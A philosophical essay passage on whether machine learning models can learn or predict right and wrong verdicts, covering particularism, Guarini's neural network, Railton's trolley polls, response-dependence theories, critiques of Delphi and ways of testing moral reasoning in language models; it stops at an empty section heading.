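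In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy argued that learning from examples does not require the examples to share a feature. He drew on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's research on how people sort things into categories. People take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, which suggests that they compare an animal with typical birds instead of checking for something that all birds share. Someone might likewise recognise cruelty by comparing an act with typical cruel acts. Dancy called the virtuous person's skill a "contentless ability" to see what matters when it matters.

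Rosch's findings count against the idea that all birds, or all cruel acts, share a single feature, but they are compatible with the kind of pattern a model needs. If a bird is anything sufficiently like a robin, a computer can identify birds by measuring the likeness, provided someone can say which similarities count and how much.

Tsu makes a related point about jade. People apply the word to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry. Whether the two are alike depends on the measure of similarity we choose. A theft and a cruel joke are very different as physical movements, but more alike if we compare how the victims feel afterwards. The dispute then depends on whether a measure that grouped morally wrong acts together could be stated without moral terms. Neither side has produced such a measure or shown that there can't be one.

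Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles, also argue against the idea of a moral skill without a pattern. They think someone could be reliable across the full range of new situations only if a limited number of features mattered and other features strengthened or cancelled them in regular ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of their critics reply that moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that can still fail in utterly new circumstances. That is a plausible account of wise people, but it removes the reason for trusting the skill in cases we can't check, such as stopping a trolley with a person's body, a situation few people have experienced.

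### Jack, Jill and a small neural network

Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how somebody could learn right from wrong without rules. Marcello Guarini took up the suggestion in a series of papers. One of them, *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (2013), describes a network that takes in a short case one phrase at a time and outputs 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible. In every case Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases also include motives, consequences or both, drawn from 14 phrases such as "to make money", "in self-defence" and "the lives of many innocents are saved".

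The network had 24 internal units and fed copies of their values back in as a working memory of the phrases so far. Guarini trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. Some cases in both sets were modelled on Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument about abortion, in which you wake up to find that someone has connected you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini labelled four training cases in which one person escaped an imposed burden by killing the other as impermissible, and four in which one person escaped such a burden by letting the other die as permissible. The network then gave the same answers in all 33 new cases of each kind.

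This is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that had only learned to pair "kills" and "imposed burden" with "impermissible" would also have got all 33 killings right. Guarini's study of how the network reached its answers is more interesting. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although Guarini had never directly trained it on a case with no motive or consequence. When Guarini replaced "kills" with a meaningless code but kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. The two features apparently had opposite effects, and killing outweighed escape from a burden when both were present.

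Guarini also compared the patterns of activity that different cases produced in the network's internal units. The network classed one killing to escape a burden as impermissible, but by a statistical measure of distance, its pattern was closer to those of the permissible cases than to those of the impermissible ones. Guarini thought this might help explain how someone can condemn abortion after rape and yet be struck by its similarity to unplugging the violinist.

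Guarini concluded that the network had learned contributory standards. Such a standard determines whether a feature counts for or against an act but does not fix how much it counts, and other features can outweigh it. Read this way, "killing is wrong" allows that killing in self-defence can be permissible. This puts Guarini between Dancy, who rejects even contributory standards, and philosophers who want rules without exceptions. An earlier paper, *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, used such networks to question whether they support Dancy's view.

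However, the network is weak evidence about how people judge. Guarini chose the labels, and anyone who labels cases by weighing killing against its benefits will produce data that suit a network that does the same. The training method may have helped too, since it rewarded the network for classifying cases before it had received all the phrases, which encourages it to treat each phrase separately. The phrases also already contained moral judgements, such as that a person was "innocent" or that a burden was "imposed", so the network never had to identify these features from a plain account of what happened.

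### What language models changed

Guarini called the network "toy-like", and it could not have processed the text of the footbridge vignette. Large language models can process any vignette, which changes the argument in two ways.

The first change favours Jackson, Pettit and Smith. The philosopher Jay Garfield had objected that a pattern must be short and clear to be learnable, and nobody has found a short, clear one even for "game". Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, points out that language systems learn the structure of a language from large amounts of text, without anyone programming in the grammar. A finite learner can therefore acquire patterns far too complicated for anyone to write down. This also fits Dancy's view, because he always said that people could manage without stating principles. *Rules*, an essay on neural networks and moral knowledge, likewise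 compares moral knowledge to the skill of an athlete, a pianist or a chess master.

The second change supports McDowell's argument. Guarini's network had no information about killing except the code for the word and the labels, so it was at least something like an outsider. A language model is trained on novels, court judgments, sermons and family quarrels, in which people who share a moral outlook explain what they find cruel, petty or brave. Delphi probably needed so few labelled examples because its underlying language model had already learned a good deal of that outlook. The success of such a model is therefore weak evidence of how an outsider would do.

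### Judging new cases without a principle

Peter Railton's account of moral intuition may explain how people judge new cases without stating a principle. He argues in *Moral Learning* (2016) that an intuition is the output of a model a person has built from experience. From infancy, people learn to predict what others want, know and feel, and how actions will affect them. When they meet a new case, they quickly imagine how an action would feel, how it would look to bystanders and how they would explain it afterwards. They can't inspect the model that produced the verdict, so they may be confident in it without knowing how to justify it.

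Similarly, when a rat rests after exploring a maze, its brain replays routes through the maze and begins to put together short cuts that the rat has never taken. Its mental map of the maze contains information about more routes than it has tried, even though the rat has no list of rules about mazes.

The psychologist Fiery Cushman offers a rival explanation of the footbridge verdict, based on habit. Someone who always flips the light switch on the way down to the cellar will flip it even when going to replace the dead bulb. In the same way, people who have learned that violent shoves are bad may recoil from a shove that would save five lives. If Cushman is right, people who reject the shove are applying an old lesson to a case it doesn't fit.

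Railton tried to separate the two explanations by polling students in an ethics class about new cases. In Beckon, you can stop the trolley by beckoning to a large man across the track, who will step in front of it and die. In Wave, you wave five workers off the track, but another man misreads the signal, steps onto the track and dies. In Bus, you shove a large man onto a suicide bomber, which kills both of them but saves five passengers. He also asked the students how their trust in a friend would change if they learned the friend had done each of these things.

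| Case | Students who would act | Would trust the friend more | Would trust the friend less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 85% | 26% | 18% |
| Wave | 87% | 20% | 13% |
| Bus | 70% | 41% | 20% |
| Beckon | 42% | 0% | 79% |
| Footbridge | 41% | 0% | 78% |

A learned dislike of shoving can't explain these answers, because most students approved of the shove in Bus and disapproved of a mere gesture in Beckon. A rule against using people also fits poorly, because the loop case uses a man to stop the trolley, as Beckon does, yet 90% would divert it. Trust fits the answers better. Railton thinks students sense something callous in a person who could bring themselves to push or beckon, and that this affects their verdict on the act. The loss of trust was more than disapproval of the act, since 41% of the students polled about the footbridge would have pushed, but none would have trusted a friend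 more for doing so.

The evidence is only suggestive, as Railton says. Each poll had between 33 and 45 students, who saw the class's earlier results before answering further questions. The Bus case also differs from the footbridge case in many ways at once. The intuitions may be less stable than Railton suggests, since in one class 56% approved of pushing by the end of term.

If Railton is roughly right, though, both sides of the older debate are partly right. The students could judge Beckon without a principle, as Dancy would expect. Beckon and the footbridge case also have something in common, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect. We find the similarity by asking what sort of person would do such a thing and how others would feel about them. It is hard to find in the trolley, the track or the movement of anyone's arms. A model would therefore need to represent people fairly well before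 it could group the two cases together.

### What would a successful model show?

Suppose a learned model predicted people's vignette verdicts on thoroughly new cases, from descriptions that contained no moral words. How much this would count against McDowell depends on how strong his claim is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions. The weaker is that no non-moral pattern is part of the meaning of a word like "cruel". A successful model would not refute this, because we might understand the word and discover only later what cruel acts have in common. The stronger version is that there is no such pattern to discover. Philosophers can't settle that by thinking about concepts alone, but a learned model could provide evidence.

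If a model correctly predicted verdicts on new vignettes after learning only from non-moral descriptions and a limited set of verdicts, that would count against the stronger version. If it had learned from human writing, McDowell could reply that it groups acts as people do because it picked up their way of seeing them. He never denied that anyone who has that outlook can judge new cases.

A trained model is a long list of numbers that determine which acts it calls wrong, and none of them is a moral term. I don't think this shows that the acts share the pattern McDowell said might not exist, because the same is true of Marta's brain. A complete description of her neurons would determine her verdicts without mentioning cruelty, but a foreigner could use it to judge new cases only by working out what Marta would say. The acts might still have nothing in common apart from her response to them.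 McDowell could therefore be right about acts even if we can build a good model of the people who judge them.

Such a model need not share their outlook, either. A con artist may know what will shock his victims without being shocked himself. The foreigner could likewise learn to recognise filial piety by living among people who value it, and still think the dancing silly. If McDowell is right, though, the foreigner could not learn to recognise it by studying the dances alone, without learning from those people.

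To test the stronger claim properly, we would have to keep the moral outlook out of the training data. This is difficult because ordinary descriptions are full of it. Words like "bully", "rescue" and "betray" both describe and evaluate. The closest we have come to such a test is the Moral Machine network, which was trained on no human writing. Agrawal and colleagues matched its performance with written principles about factors such as age and species, so there is clearly a pattern in that small area. But dilemmas with so few factors were likely to have one anyway, and McDowell's claim concerns the whole range of acts that people call right or wrong.

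A model's failure would be just as hard to interpret, because a model can miss a pattern that exists. Older language models did this when they condemned people for running a marathon to win.

McDowell's claim is also about which acts moral words correctly apply to, and people may apply those words incorrectly. If Marta and everyone like her refuse to push because they are squeamish, a model could find a perfectly regular pattern in their verdicts, but it would be a pattern in what makes people squeamish.

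## Must a correct model contain the moral standard itself?

A model that predicted Marta's refusals perfectly would still not show whether she was right to refuse or just squeamish. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to predict what she will answer after reading the footbridge vignette, or what she would do on the bridge. For that, a model has to represent how Marta thinks, including her beliefs about right and wrong, whether or not those beliefs are true.

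Reflective verdicts also require a standard for what counts as reflecting well. Marta's verdict might change if she learned how fast the trolley was moving, took a tranquilliser, spent a month reading Frances Kamm or had a child. We might be able to predict each change using psychology, but we can't use it to determine which changes are improvements. That looks like a moral question, or at least a normative one (about how people should think rather than how they do).

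Correct verdicts are by definition the ones that agree with the moral standard, so a correct model's verdicts must agree with it too. The model might still not contain the standard in any form we would recognise. If Marta were an infallible moral judge, an accurate model of her psychology would always give the right verdicts, even though it consisted entirely of facts about Marta. But we could not rely on that model until we had some reason to think her infallible, and the obvious way to get one is to compare her verdicts with the standard.

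### Knowing a standard without accepting it

People can know a standard without caring about it. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), Michael Smith borrows an example from Philippa Foot, an old rule of etiquette that requires you to answer a letter in the third person if it was written in the third person. Somebody may recognise this rule and apply it correctly to any letter without embracing it. Smith thinks morality is different, because a person who judges an act to be right has some motive to do it unless exhaustion, despair or some other failure of rationality interferes. Even if this is true of people, a computer program can apply a moral rule as mechanically as a rule about letters.

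Language models can also give one answer about what is right and another about what people do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on stories in which somebody witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The crime had one of four levels of severity, and the culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. The researchers asked three questions about each story: "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?"

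On average, the models answered that reporting was right more than 90% of the time, but predicted that people would do it only about half the time. The closer the relationship between the culprit and the witness, the less often they predicted a report. In one story, the witness's best friend breaks into a house. The model o3-mini answered that reporting the friend was right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the responsibility to act, but predicted that people wouldn't do it, out of loyalty. The models' answers about what they would do themselves were much closer to their answers about what was right than to their predictions about people.

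So one system can answer the two questions separately, though either answer may be wrong. The researchers compared the predictions about people with four annotators' answers on 80 stories and found correlations above .74. But they had asked the annotators whether somebody should report each crime, not whether people would. The answers about rightness are also hard to interpret, since a model could answer "yes" because it has learned what respectable people say. The researchers worry that models which give loyalty so little weight favour some cultures' values over others'. Whether this is a moral mistake depends on how much loyalty a person owes to a friend or a brother, and we can't settle that by asking the models more questions of these three kinds.

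### Theories that define rightness by ideal reactions

Some philosophers hold that the correct verdict simply is a reflective verdict of the right kind. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives the general form of such a theory:

x is wrong = any being of kind B who considered x under conditions C would disapprove of x

Under these theories, whether an act is wrong depends on how certain beings would respond to it, so philosophers call them response-dependence theories. Three well-known ones differ in whose responses matter and under what conditions.

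| Theory | Defines | Whose reactions count | Under which conditions | Which reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roderick Firth (1952) | Moral terms such as "wrong" | An ideal observer, otherwise a normal person | Knows and vividly imagines every non-moral fact, and is impartial, calm and consistent | Disapproval, in the case of "wrong" |
| David Lewis (1989) | Value in general | "We", which may shrink to the speaker alone | Imagines the thing as fully as possible | Desiring to desire it |
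| Michael Smith (1994) | Rightness | Everyone, if fully rational | Has full information and coherent desires | Wanting people to do the act in those circumstances |

Lewis's choice of reaction is the least familiar. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan 2021) explains that Lewis thought valuing something is desiring to desire it. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away desires to smoke without valuing it. Marta might likewise have no desire to push the man but wish she had one. If she would still wish this after vividly imagining what pushing involves, then Lewis's theory counts her wish rather than her reluctance, which is squeamishness.

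Theories of this kind ought to appeal to scientists. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his paper from the symposium, says his theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology. Smith wants to solve a puzzle about moral judgements. They seem to be beliefs, which can be true or false, and they also seem to move people to act, but beliefs about the world don't usually move anyone without a desire. If judging an act right means believing that you would want to do it under ideal conditions, the judgement is a belief and its connection with desire is no longer mysterious.

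If one of these theories is true, a perfect model of reflective verdicts would give the right answers, as long as its builders had chosen the right conditions. The modeller in the forum argument held a similar view.

Lewis's version would not settle the footbridge case by itself, because it concerns what is valuable and not directly which acts are right. Nolan quotes Lewis's opinion that consequentialism, which judges acts by how much good they produce, is "all wrong as everyday ethics". In letters from 1991, Lewis distinguished promoting a value in the world from pursuing it in one's own life. Marta might want as few people as possible to die, and also want not to be someone who kills. The first desire favours pushing and the second opposes it. She might still have both desires after any amount of vivid imagining, and Lewis believed that some conflicts between values cannot be resolved.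 A model could therefore be right about everything Marta values and still not give a verdict.

### Why should ideal reactions count?

David Enoch objected in 2005 that these theories can't explain why the conditions should be ideal. When two people disagree about the time, we trust the one with the better watch and eyesight, because they are more likely to be right about something that doesn't depend on either of them. A philosopher who thinks reactions make acts right can't give this explanation, since there is no independent fact for the reactions to match. Critics suspect that such philosophers choose their conditions to get the answers they already believed.

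David Sobel replied, in a debate about what is good for a person, that information has a different role. Suppose Marta likes the sound of a dish because she doesn't know that it contains liver. Her liking is not really a response to that dish. If we tell her about the liver, we learn how she reacts to the dish itself, and we can want to know this without assuming that there is an independent fact about how good the dish is. Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. *Normative Reasons* gives two further replies to Enoch. The first is that even if colours depend on how things look to us, we can still say that good light and normal eyesight are the conditions that count. The second is that when we ordinarily talk about reasons, we assume only that people can be mistaken about them, which doesn't require a reality independent of all reactions.

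Sobel's reply is convincing for facts about the act. If the man on the footbridge was hoping to be pushed, it would justify telling Marta so. But Firth's observer must also be calm and impartial. A furious mother whose child is among the five may understand exactly what the push involves, so we would need another reason to discount her verdict.

We could easily choose conditions that never fail. If we defined the ideal beings as those who disapprove of wrong acts and nothing else, the formula would be true but useless. Vallentyne points out that we could define squareness the same way, as whatever perfect detectors of squares would perceive as square.

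It is hard to do better without relying on a standard. *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* (Koons, 2003) summarises an argument for this by Hallvard Lillehammer. Suppose that calm reactions count for more than angry ones. If this is simply a fact, at least one normative fact doesn't depend on reactions. If it is true because people would accept it under suitable conditions, we need to explain what makes those conditions suitable. Any explanation either relies on further conditions, which need explaining in the same way, and so on forever, or relies on calmness again, which is circular.

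A defender could accept this circularity, but people's approval of the conditions they judge under doesn't show that those conditions are good. Calm, well-informed people mostly do think calmness helps, and it would be alarming if they didn't. However, members of a clan who care only about their relatives might approve of their partiality just as steadily.

Another response is to bring a normative term into the definition. King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, distinguishes theories about how an observer would respond from theories about how it would be fitting to respond, and argues that the second kind has advantages but also problems. King is writing mainly about art, but in ethics the second kind of theory would define a wrong act as one that merits disapproval. Koons observes that slavery always merited outrage, even if most people were once incapable of feeling any. This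 result is much more attractive, but a model can't learn which reactions an act merits just from the reactions people would have.

It is also unclear which emotional reaction a model should use to identify wrong acts. Koons describes a Tibetan monk who survived a massacre by Chinese soldiers and felt sad about the stain on the soldiers' souls. Other people would feel anger or disgust, and none of these responses would be inappropriate. Anger can also be an appropriate response to incompetence. Koons concludes that no single emotion distinguishes wrong acts, and that our emotions respond to a standard they don't create.

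A model could use judgements instead of emotions, as most learned models do. Koons finds theories based on judgements less worrying, because we can criticise a judgement as irrational more easily than an emotion. But if an act is wrong because ideal judges would judge it wrong, the judges must base their judgement on something other than what they will conclude.

### Would full information lead to a single verdict?

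Sobel and the philosopher Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that nobody could have full information in the way these theories require, even if everyone agreed that it was the right condition. The person would have to know vividly what different experiences are like, not just a long list of facts, and some experiences exclude others. For example, part of growing up in an isolated religious community is not knowing how other people live, so somebody who vividly remembers a hundred other lives can't know what that is like from the inside.

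The person might take in these lives one at a time, but then her verdicts could easily depend on the order. The order of just two trolley cases influenced ethics professors, and she would have to absorb thousands of lives. Rosati also doubted that someone so changed would have any authority over the person she used to be.

A correct model may not need to contain the whole standard. Lewis asks people to imagine only the thing they are evaluating. For the footbridge case, Marta would have to imagine pushing and being pushed, lying on the track, and living with the deaths afterwards. That is a lot to imagine, but not obviously impossible. A model that predicted her responses could also try these experiences in many orders and report a verdict only when every order led to the same one.

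People may still disagree after all this. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this a recurring problem for dispositional theories. On Vallentyne's simple formula, an act is wrong only if all the relevant beings disapprove of it and permissible only if they all approve, so an act that divides them is neither. He thinks a theory can be acceptable with a few such acts but not with many. Lewis would let "we" cover fewer people, perhaps only the speaker. Marta and her friend could then disagree about what is valuable and both be speaking the truth.

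Smith's theory has a more drastic consequence. He defines rightness by what all fully rational people would want, so lasting disagreement among them would mean that nothing was right. In the symposium by Smith and colleagues, he allows that such a theory could correctly describe what we mean by moral words even though nothing fits the description. So if a model's results established beyond doubt that fully informed people would disagree about the footbridge, the correct report would depend on which theory is true. It could be that there is no verdict, that there is one verdict for Marta and another for her friend, or that nothing at all is right.

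### If everyone approved of torture, would it be right?

Opponents think all these theories reverse the order of explanation. If ideal observers would condemn torture, that is because torture is wrong, not the other way round. Plato's *Euthyphro* raises the same question about the gods and what is holy. One way to test the two views is to ask whether torturing people for fun would be right if everyone approved of it. Most people think it obviously would not.

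Children seem to answer a simpler version of this question in the same way. From the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues asked children whether various kinds of bad behaviour at school would be all right if the school had no rule against them, or if a teacher allowed them. Young children typically answered that hitting another child would still be wrong, but that breaking a rule about clothes or seating would be fine if the school dropped the rule. Turiel called the first kind of rule moral and the second conventional.

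The division is less sharp than it first appeared. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues reported in 2007 that adults were much more willing to accept an officer whipping a drunken sailor if it happened three hundred years ago, when the practice was common and legal, than if it happened today.

Turiel's findings concern how people think about morality, and people could be wrong about it. The findings also don't refute the theories in the table, because an ideal observer who disapproves of hitting will still disapprove after a teacher has allowed it. But they set an odd requirement for a learned model. The model learns its verdicts from records of what people approve and disapprove of, yet to predict people's answers about a world in which everyone approves of torture, it has to output "it's wrong".

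Defenders of ideal reactions can also give that answer if they fix whose reactions count. Vallentyne compares several ways of doing this.

| Reactions that count | Torture for fun, in a world where everyone approves of it |
|---|---|
| Those of the torturer's own society at the time | Permissible |
| Those of fully rational and perfectly benevolent beings | Wrong, if such beings would disapprove |
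| Those of our society now, whatever world the torture happens in | Wrong, since we disapprove |

Vallentyne compares the fixed versions to a definition of water as anything with the same chemical structure as the clear liquid that actually flows in our rivers. We use the rivers to pick out H2O, but water would still be H2O if something else flowed in them. In the same way, we might use our disapproval to pick out a feature of acts, such as failing to maximise happiness, and wrongness would be that feature. Acts with that feature would still be wrong in a world where nobody disapproved of them. He concludes that the fixed versions are a form of objectivism, in which our reactions only help us to find the standard.

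This would help someone building a model. Once people's reflective verdicts had revealed the feature, the model could detect it directly and would no longer need to represent people. But Vallentyne counts any list of alternatives as a single feature, even a long list of unrelated ones. If McDowell is right that wrong acts have no non-moral pattern in common, the feature still exists as such a list, but no model could learn it from examples.

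Lewis was not satisfied with fixing the standard to our actual dispositions. He pointed out that human psychology could have been different, and that even under ideal conditions we might have valued "seasickness and petty sleaze above all else". Fixing the standard let him deny that these things would then have been valuable, but he thought it made the worry harder to express without removing it. He wrote that his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that it comes "too close for comfort".

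People in the torture-loving world could also fix the standard by what they actually approve of. When they called torture "right", they would then be speaking as truly as we do when we call it wrong. An engineer there could train a model on their reflective verdicts and have as much reason to trust it as an engineer here has to trust a model trained on ours. Anyone who thinks the other engineer's model would be mistaken, and not just that "right" has a different meaning there, has to believe in a standard independent of both groups' reactions.

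### Is a consistent set of views enough?

Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and judgements until they fit, seems to offer a way to improve verdicts without a standard to check them against. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes two versions. In the modest one, people only make minor corrections to the views they already have. In the ambitious one, they consider every plausible alternative and the arguments for it, and may change their minds completely. Rawls thought the ambitious version was the important one for moral philosophy, though he doubted anyone could fully carry it out.

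Suppose that Marta starts with three beliefs:

- The man at the switch may divert the trolley.
- The man on the footbridge may not push.
- There is no important moral difference between the two cases.

Marta can't keep all three beliefs. Thomson rejected the third in 1985 and later rejected the first. Someone impressed by Greene's criticism of our intuitions might reject the second. Any of these changes would make Marta's beliefs consistent, so she can't choose between them on consistency alone. She could keep the two beliefs she is surest of, but other people may be surest of a different two.

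Peter Singer objected in 1974 that fitting our intuitions is the wrong aim. He suspected that many of them come from religions we no longer believe in, from warped attitudes to sex, or from customs that helped groups survive in conditions that no longer exist. A moral theory that matched them would only preserve these influences in a tidy form. He also complained that, if a good fit makes a theory valid, people who start with different judgements can reach different but equally valid theories.

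Defenders of the ambitious version can answer the first complaint. If Marta learns that one of her judgements comes from a taboo she no longer accepts, she has a reason to give it up, and Rawls's method lets her do so. Singer's own argument would then be part of her reflection. They can answer the second complaint only by showing that people would converge, or by treating equilibrium as evidence of what is right rather than as what makes it right. *On the limits of idealized values* draws this distinction and notes that some philosophers take equilibrium to determine what is valuable. If equilibrium is only evidence, a person could reach a perfect equilibrium and still be wrong.

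One reason to expect this is that people who drop a value may never take it up again, a worry raised in the post that started the forum argument. Suppose each round of reflection carries a 1% chance (an invented figure) that Marta permanently abandons a value by mistake. After 200 rounds, the chance that she still holds it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. More reflection would make the loss more likely, and her final views would be stable.

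Marta could guard against this by recording her original judgements and comparing her final views with them. If she had stopped caring about individual freedom, she would notice. But then she would be using her original judgements as a standard, and Singer's objection was that they don't deserve to be one. She might have been right to drop some of them. To tell a value she lost by accident from a prejudice she outgrew, she would need to know something about which values are worth keeping.

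### Is a science of evaluation different from moral philosophy?

The modeller in the forum said that a science of evaluation would supply an external standard for ethics. The critic replied that moral philosophy already aimed to find such a standard, so the distinction was moot.

Predicting a judgement is different from determining whether it is correct, and logic illustrates the difference better than ethics. Many people reason that rain makes the street wet, the street is wet, and so it must have rained. A psychologist can predict who will make this inference, and a logician can show that it is invalid, since someone may have washed the street. Better predictions alone would not expose the mistake, because a perfect model of these people would reproduce it. Similarly, a perfect model of people who despise a minority would reproduce their approval of mistreating that minority.

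If one of the theories about ideal reactions is true, the modeller's science could in principle supply correct verdicts. But moral philosophers would first have to show that the theory is true and say which conditions are ideal. The science could still help them a great deal. It might show, for instance, that people abandon a verdict whenever they learn a certain fact, which most moral philosophers would want to know. Someone who believes there is no moral standard can go further and say that the science would tell us everything there is to know, but on that view none of the verdicts it predicted would be correct or incorrect.

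Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, accused Delphi's developers of sliding from describing moral judgements to prescribing them. Such a model is trained to give a high probability to the answers that people recorded, so at best it will reproduce the spread of answers that a poll of the same people would have found at the time. Talat and colleagues contrast this with a contest in which visitors guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. The ox's weight could be measured, but they deny that morality is an empirical question of that sort. Prejudice against Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, and a model trained on typical verdicts there could inherit it.

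They also complain that Delphi's training data mix moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, and answered "you shouldn't" when asked about a pregnant woman or a Mormon drinking coffee. Turiel's questions would help separate these cases. Many people would say that a Mormon could drink coffee if the church dropped its rule, but nobody thinks a rule change would make soy milk safe for someone allergic to soy. A model that learns only the answers "bad" and "you shouldn't" cannot learn this difference from them.

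Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, that is, of what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that a moral judgement is by nature a claim about how things ought to be, so a system that outputs such judgements is prescriptive whatever its developers intend. This is too strong, because a model that outputs "80% of respondents would call this wrong" describes people's views without recommending anything. But Delphi outputs "it's wrong", and its developers hoped to make other AI systems better informed about ethics. Another system that acts on Delphi's verdicts treats them as a guide to what is right.

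Delphi's developers reply partly that they never offered it as an authority, and the website warned people not to use its outputs as advice. They also argued that AI systems with millions of users already make decisions with moral implications, so builders can't wait for humanity to settle its disagreements. That is a good reason to give such systems some moral guidance, but it doesn't show that the guidance should come from an average of crowdworkers' verdicts. When Jiang and colleagues later corrected Delphi with rules such as "do not kill", they used a standard they had chosen themselves.

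Talat and colleagues would prefer safety measures that, like seat belts, need no moral reasoning from the machine. People still have to decide which measures are worth having, but everyone can see who made the decision and argue with them. Talat and colleagues consider this essential because societies form their ethical views through debate and dissent. Opponents of slavery had to argue against what most people around them accepted, so an average of the moral judgements of their time would have gone against them.

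A model of reflective verdicts, unlike Delphi, might predict where such a debate would end. Even a perfect prediction would not replace the debate, just as a defendant would still have a right to a trial if the jury's verdict could be predicted perfectly. This is an objection to letting the model decide, but the predicted verdict could still be correct.

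## How could a model be checked on cases that nobody can stage?

Researchers cannot stage a case in which someone pushes a man off a bridge, so they have to check a model's verdict on it indirectly. They can ask people about new vignettes, compare survey answers with real decisions, stage milder versions of the dilemma, or examine the model's internal workings, but these checks give evidence about different things.

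### Registering predictions about new cases

The easiest check is to write cases that nobody has judged, record the model's predictions, and then ask people for their verdicts. Recording the predictions first stops the modeller from adjusting the model until it fits those verdicts. Using new cases also stops a language model from repeating published answers, as it could with the footbridge case.

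Pairs of cases that differ in one feature are the most informative. Suppose smoke is spreading towards five sleeping hotel guests, and the porter can vent it into a corridor where it will kill one other guest. In a second version, the vent stays open only because that guest's body props up the flap. A model that had learned Rule A, under which only the number of deaths matters, would predict the same approval for both versions. A model that had learned Rule B, which also forbids using anyone to save others, would predict less approval for the second. A small survey on this pair could distinguish the two rules, but even a million switch cases could not, because both rules give the same verdict on them.

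Writing many such pairs by hand is slow. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, generated them from a causal diagram in which three things vary. The harm is either a means to something good or a side effect. It either depends on the agent or would have happened anyway. The agent either causes it or fails to stop somebody else from causing it. Each story therefore has eight versions. GPT-4 filled in the details for 50 stories, which gave a test set of 400 items called OffTheRails.

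In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, which requires closing a popular part of it for a while. In the versions where this harm is avoidable, that part stays open unless she renovates. In the versions where it is unavoidable, that part will close anyway because the city has ordered construction there. In the versions about failing to act, a colleague is about to renovate the park and Noor doesn't prevent it.

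Fränken and colleagues asked 100 people to rate versions of ten stories, all with mild harms, because severe harm can hide the effects of other factors. They had registered three predictions, that people would find an act less permissible and the harm more intentional if the harm was a means to an end, if it was avoidable, or if the agent caused it by acting.

| Change to the story | Change in permissibility rating | Change in intention rating |
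|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means, not a side effect | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| Harm is avoidable, not unavoidable | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Agent acts, instead of failing to prevent | +0.08 | +0.03 |

The first two predictions held, although the effects were small. The third failed, and people rated causing harm by acting as slightly more permissible than failing to prevent it. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long out of date, showed the same pattern as people for means and for avoidable harm, and their permissibility ratings correlated with people's.

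The effect of means may be small because of how GPT-4 wrote the stories. It could not reliably keep means and side effects apart when it produced both at once, so the researchers generated them separately and supervised that stage. Even then, some labels are doubtful. The paper quotes a version of Noor's story in which the closure is labelled a means. But Noor would still go ahead if the builders could work with the whole park open, so by the test that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used for the loop case, the closure looks more like a side effect. Fränken and colleagues suggest another problem, that readers may assume somebody else would renovate the park if Noor didn't.

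A model can therefore fail this check because of a badly written vignette. It can also pass by chance. If a modeller predicts only the direction of three effects, coin tosses would get all three right one time in eight, so it is better to register the expected sizes too. Even if the model does well, the check tests only its verdicts on vignettes.

### Is the model responding to the right features?

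If we can't check a model's answer to a case, we might check whether it answers similar cases for good reasons. In *Nature* in 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors published a roadmap for testing this. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, explains their distinction between moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is giving them because of morally relevant considerations. They think competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale.

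They recommend changing both relevant and irrelevant features of a case. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but fine if you are planning a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether you lie on a Monday or a Tuesday. They also want adversarial cases, which are new and designed to lead a model towards a plausible wrong answer. One of theirs involves artificial insemination that makes a child's father also the child's half-brother, as could happen if the man's own father donated the sperm. A model that had learned to condemn anything resembling incest might condemn this, though no relatives have sex. Testers should also vary the format, since some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a brief reply.

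Most existing tests are easier than this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain that evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgements on carefully chosen cases. Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues criticise ready-made scenarios for a similar reason. They found that several models did worse than people on new cases that mixed irrelevant details with important ones. Models have since improved, and the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes current systems as probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. If so, they may be worse at predicting the median person's verdict on a vignette unless explicitly asked to.

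A test of competence comes closer to reflective and correct verdicts than a test of matching does, but the testers have to decide which considerations are relevant. They can easily decide that the day of the week is irrelevant. In the footbridge case, people disagree about whether it matters that the man's body stops the trolley, so testers who marked this feature as relevant would be taking a side. Haas and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty when they point out that norms differ between cultures and suggest that different cultures may need separate evaluations.

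### Comparing surveys with real decisions

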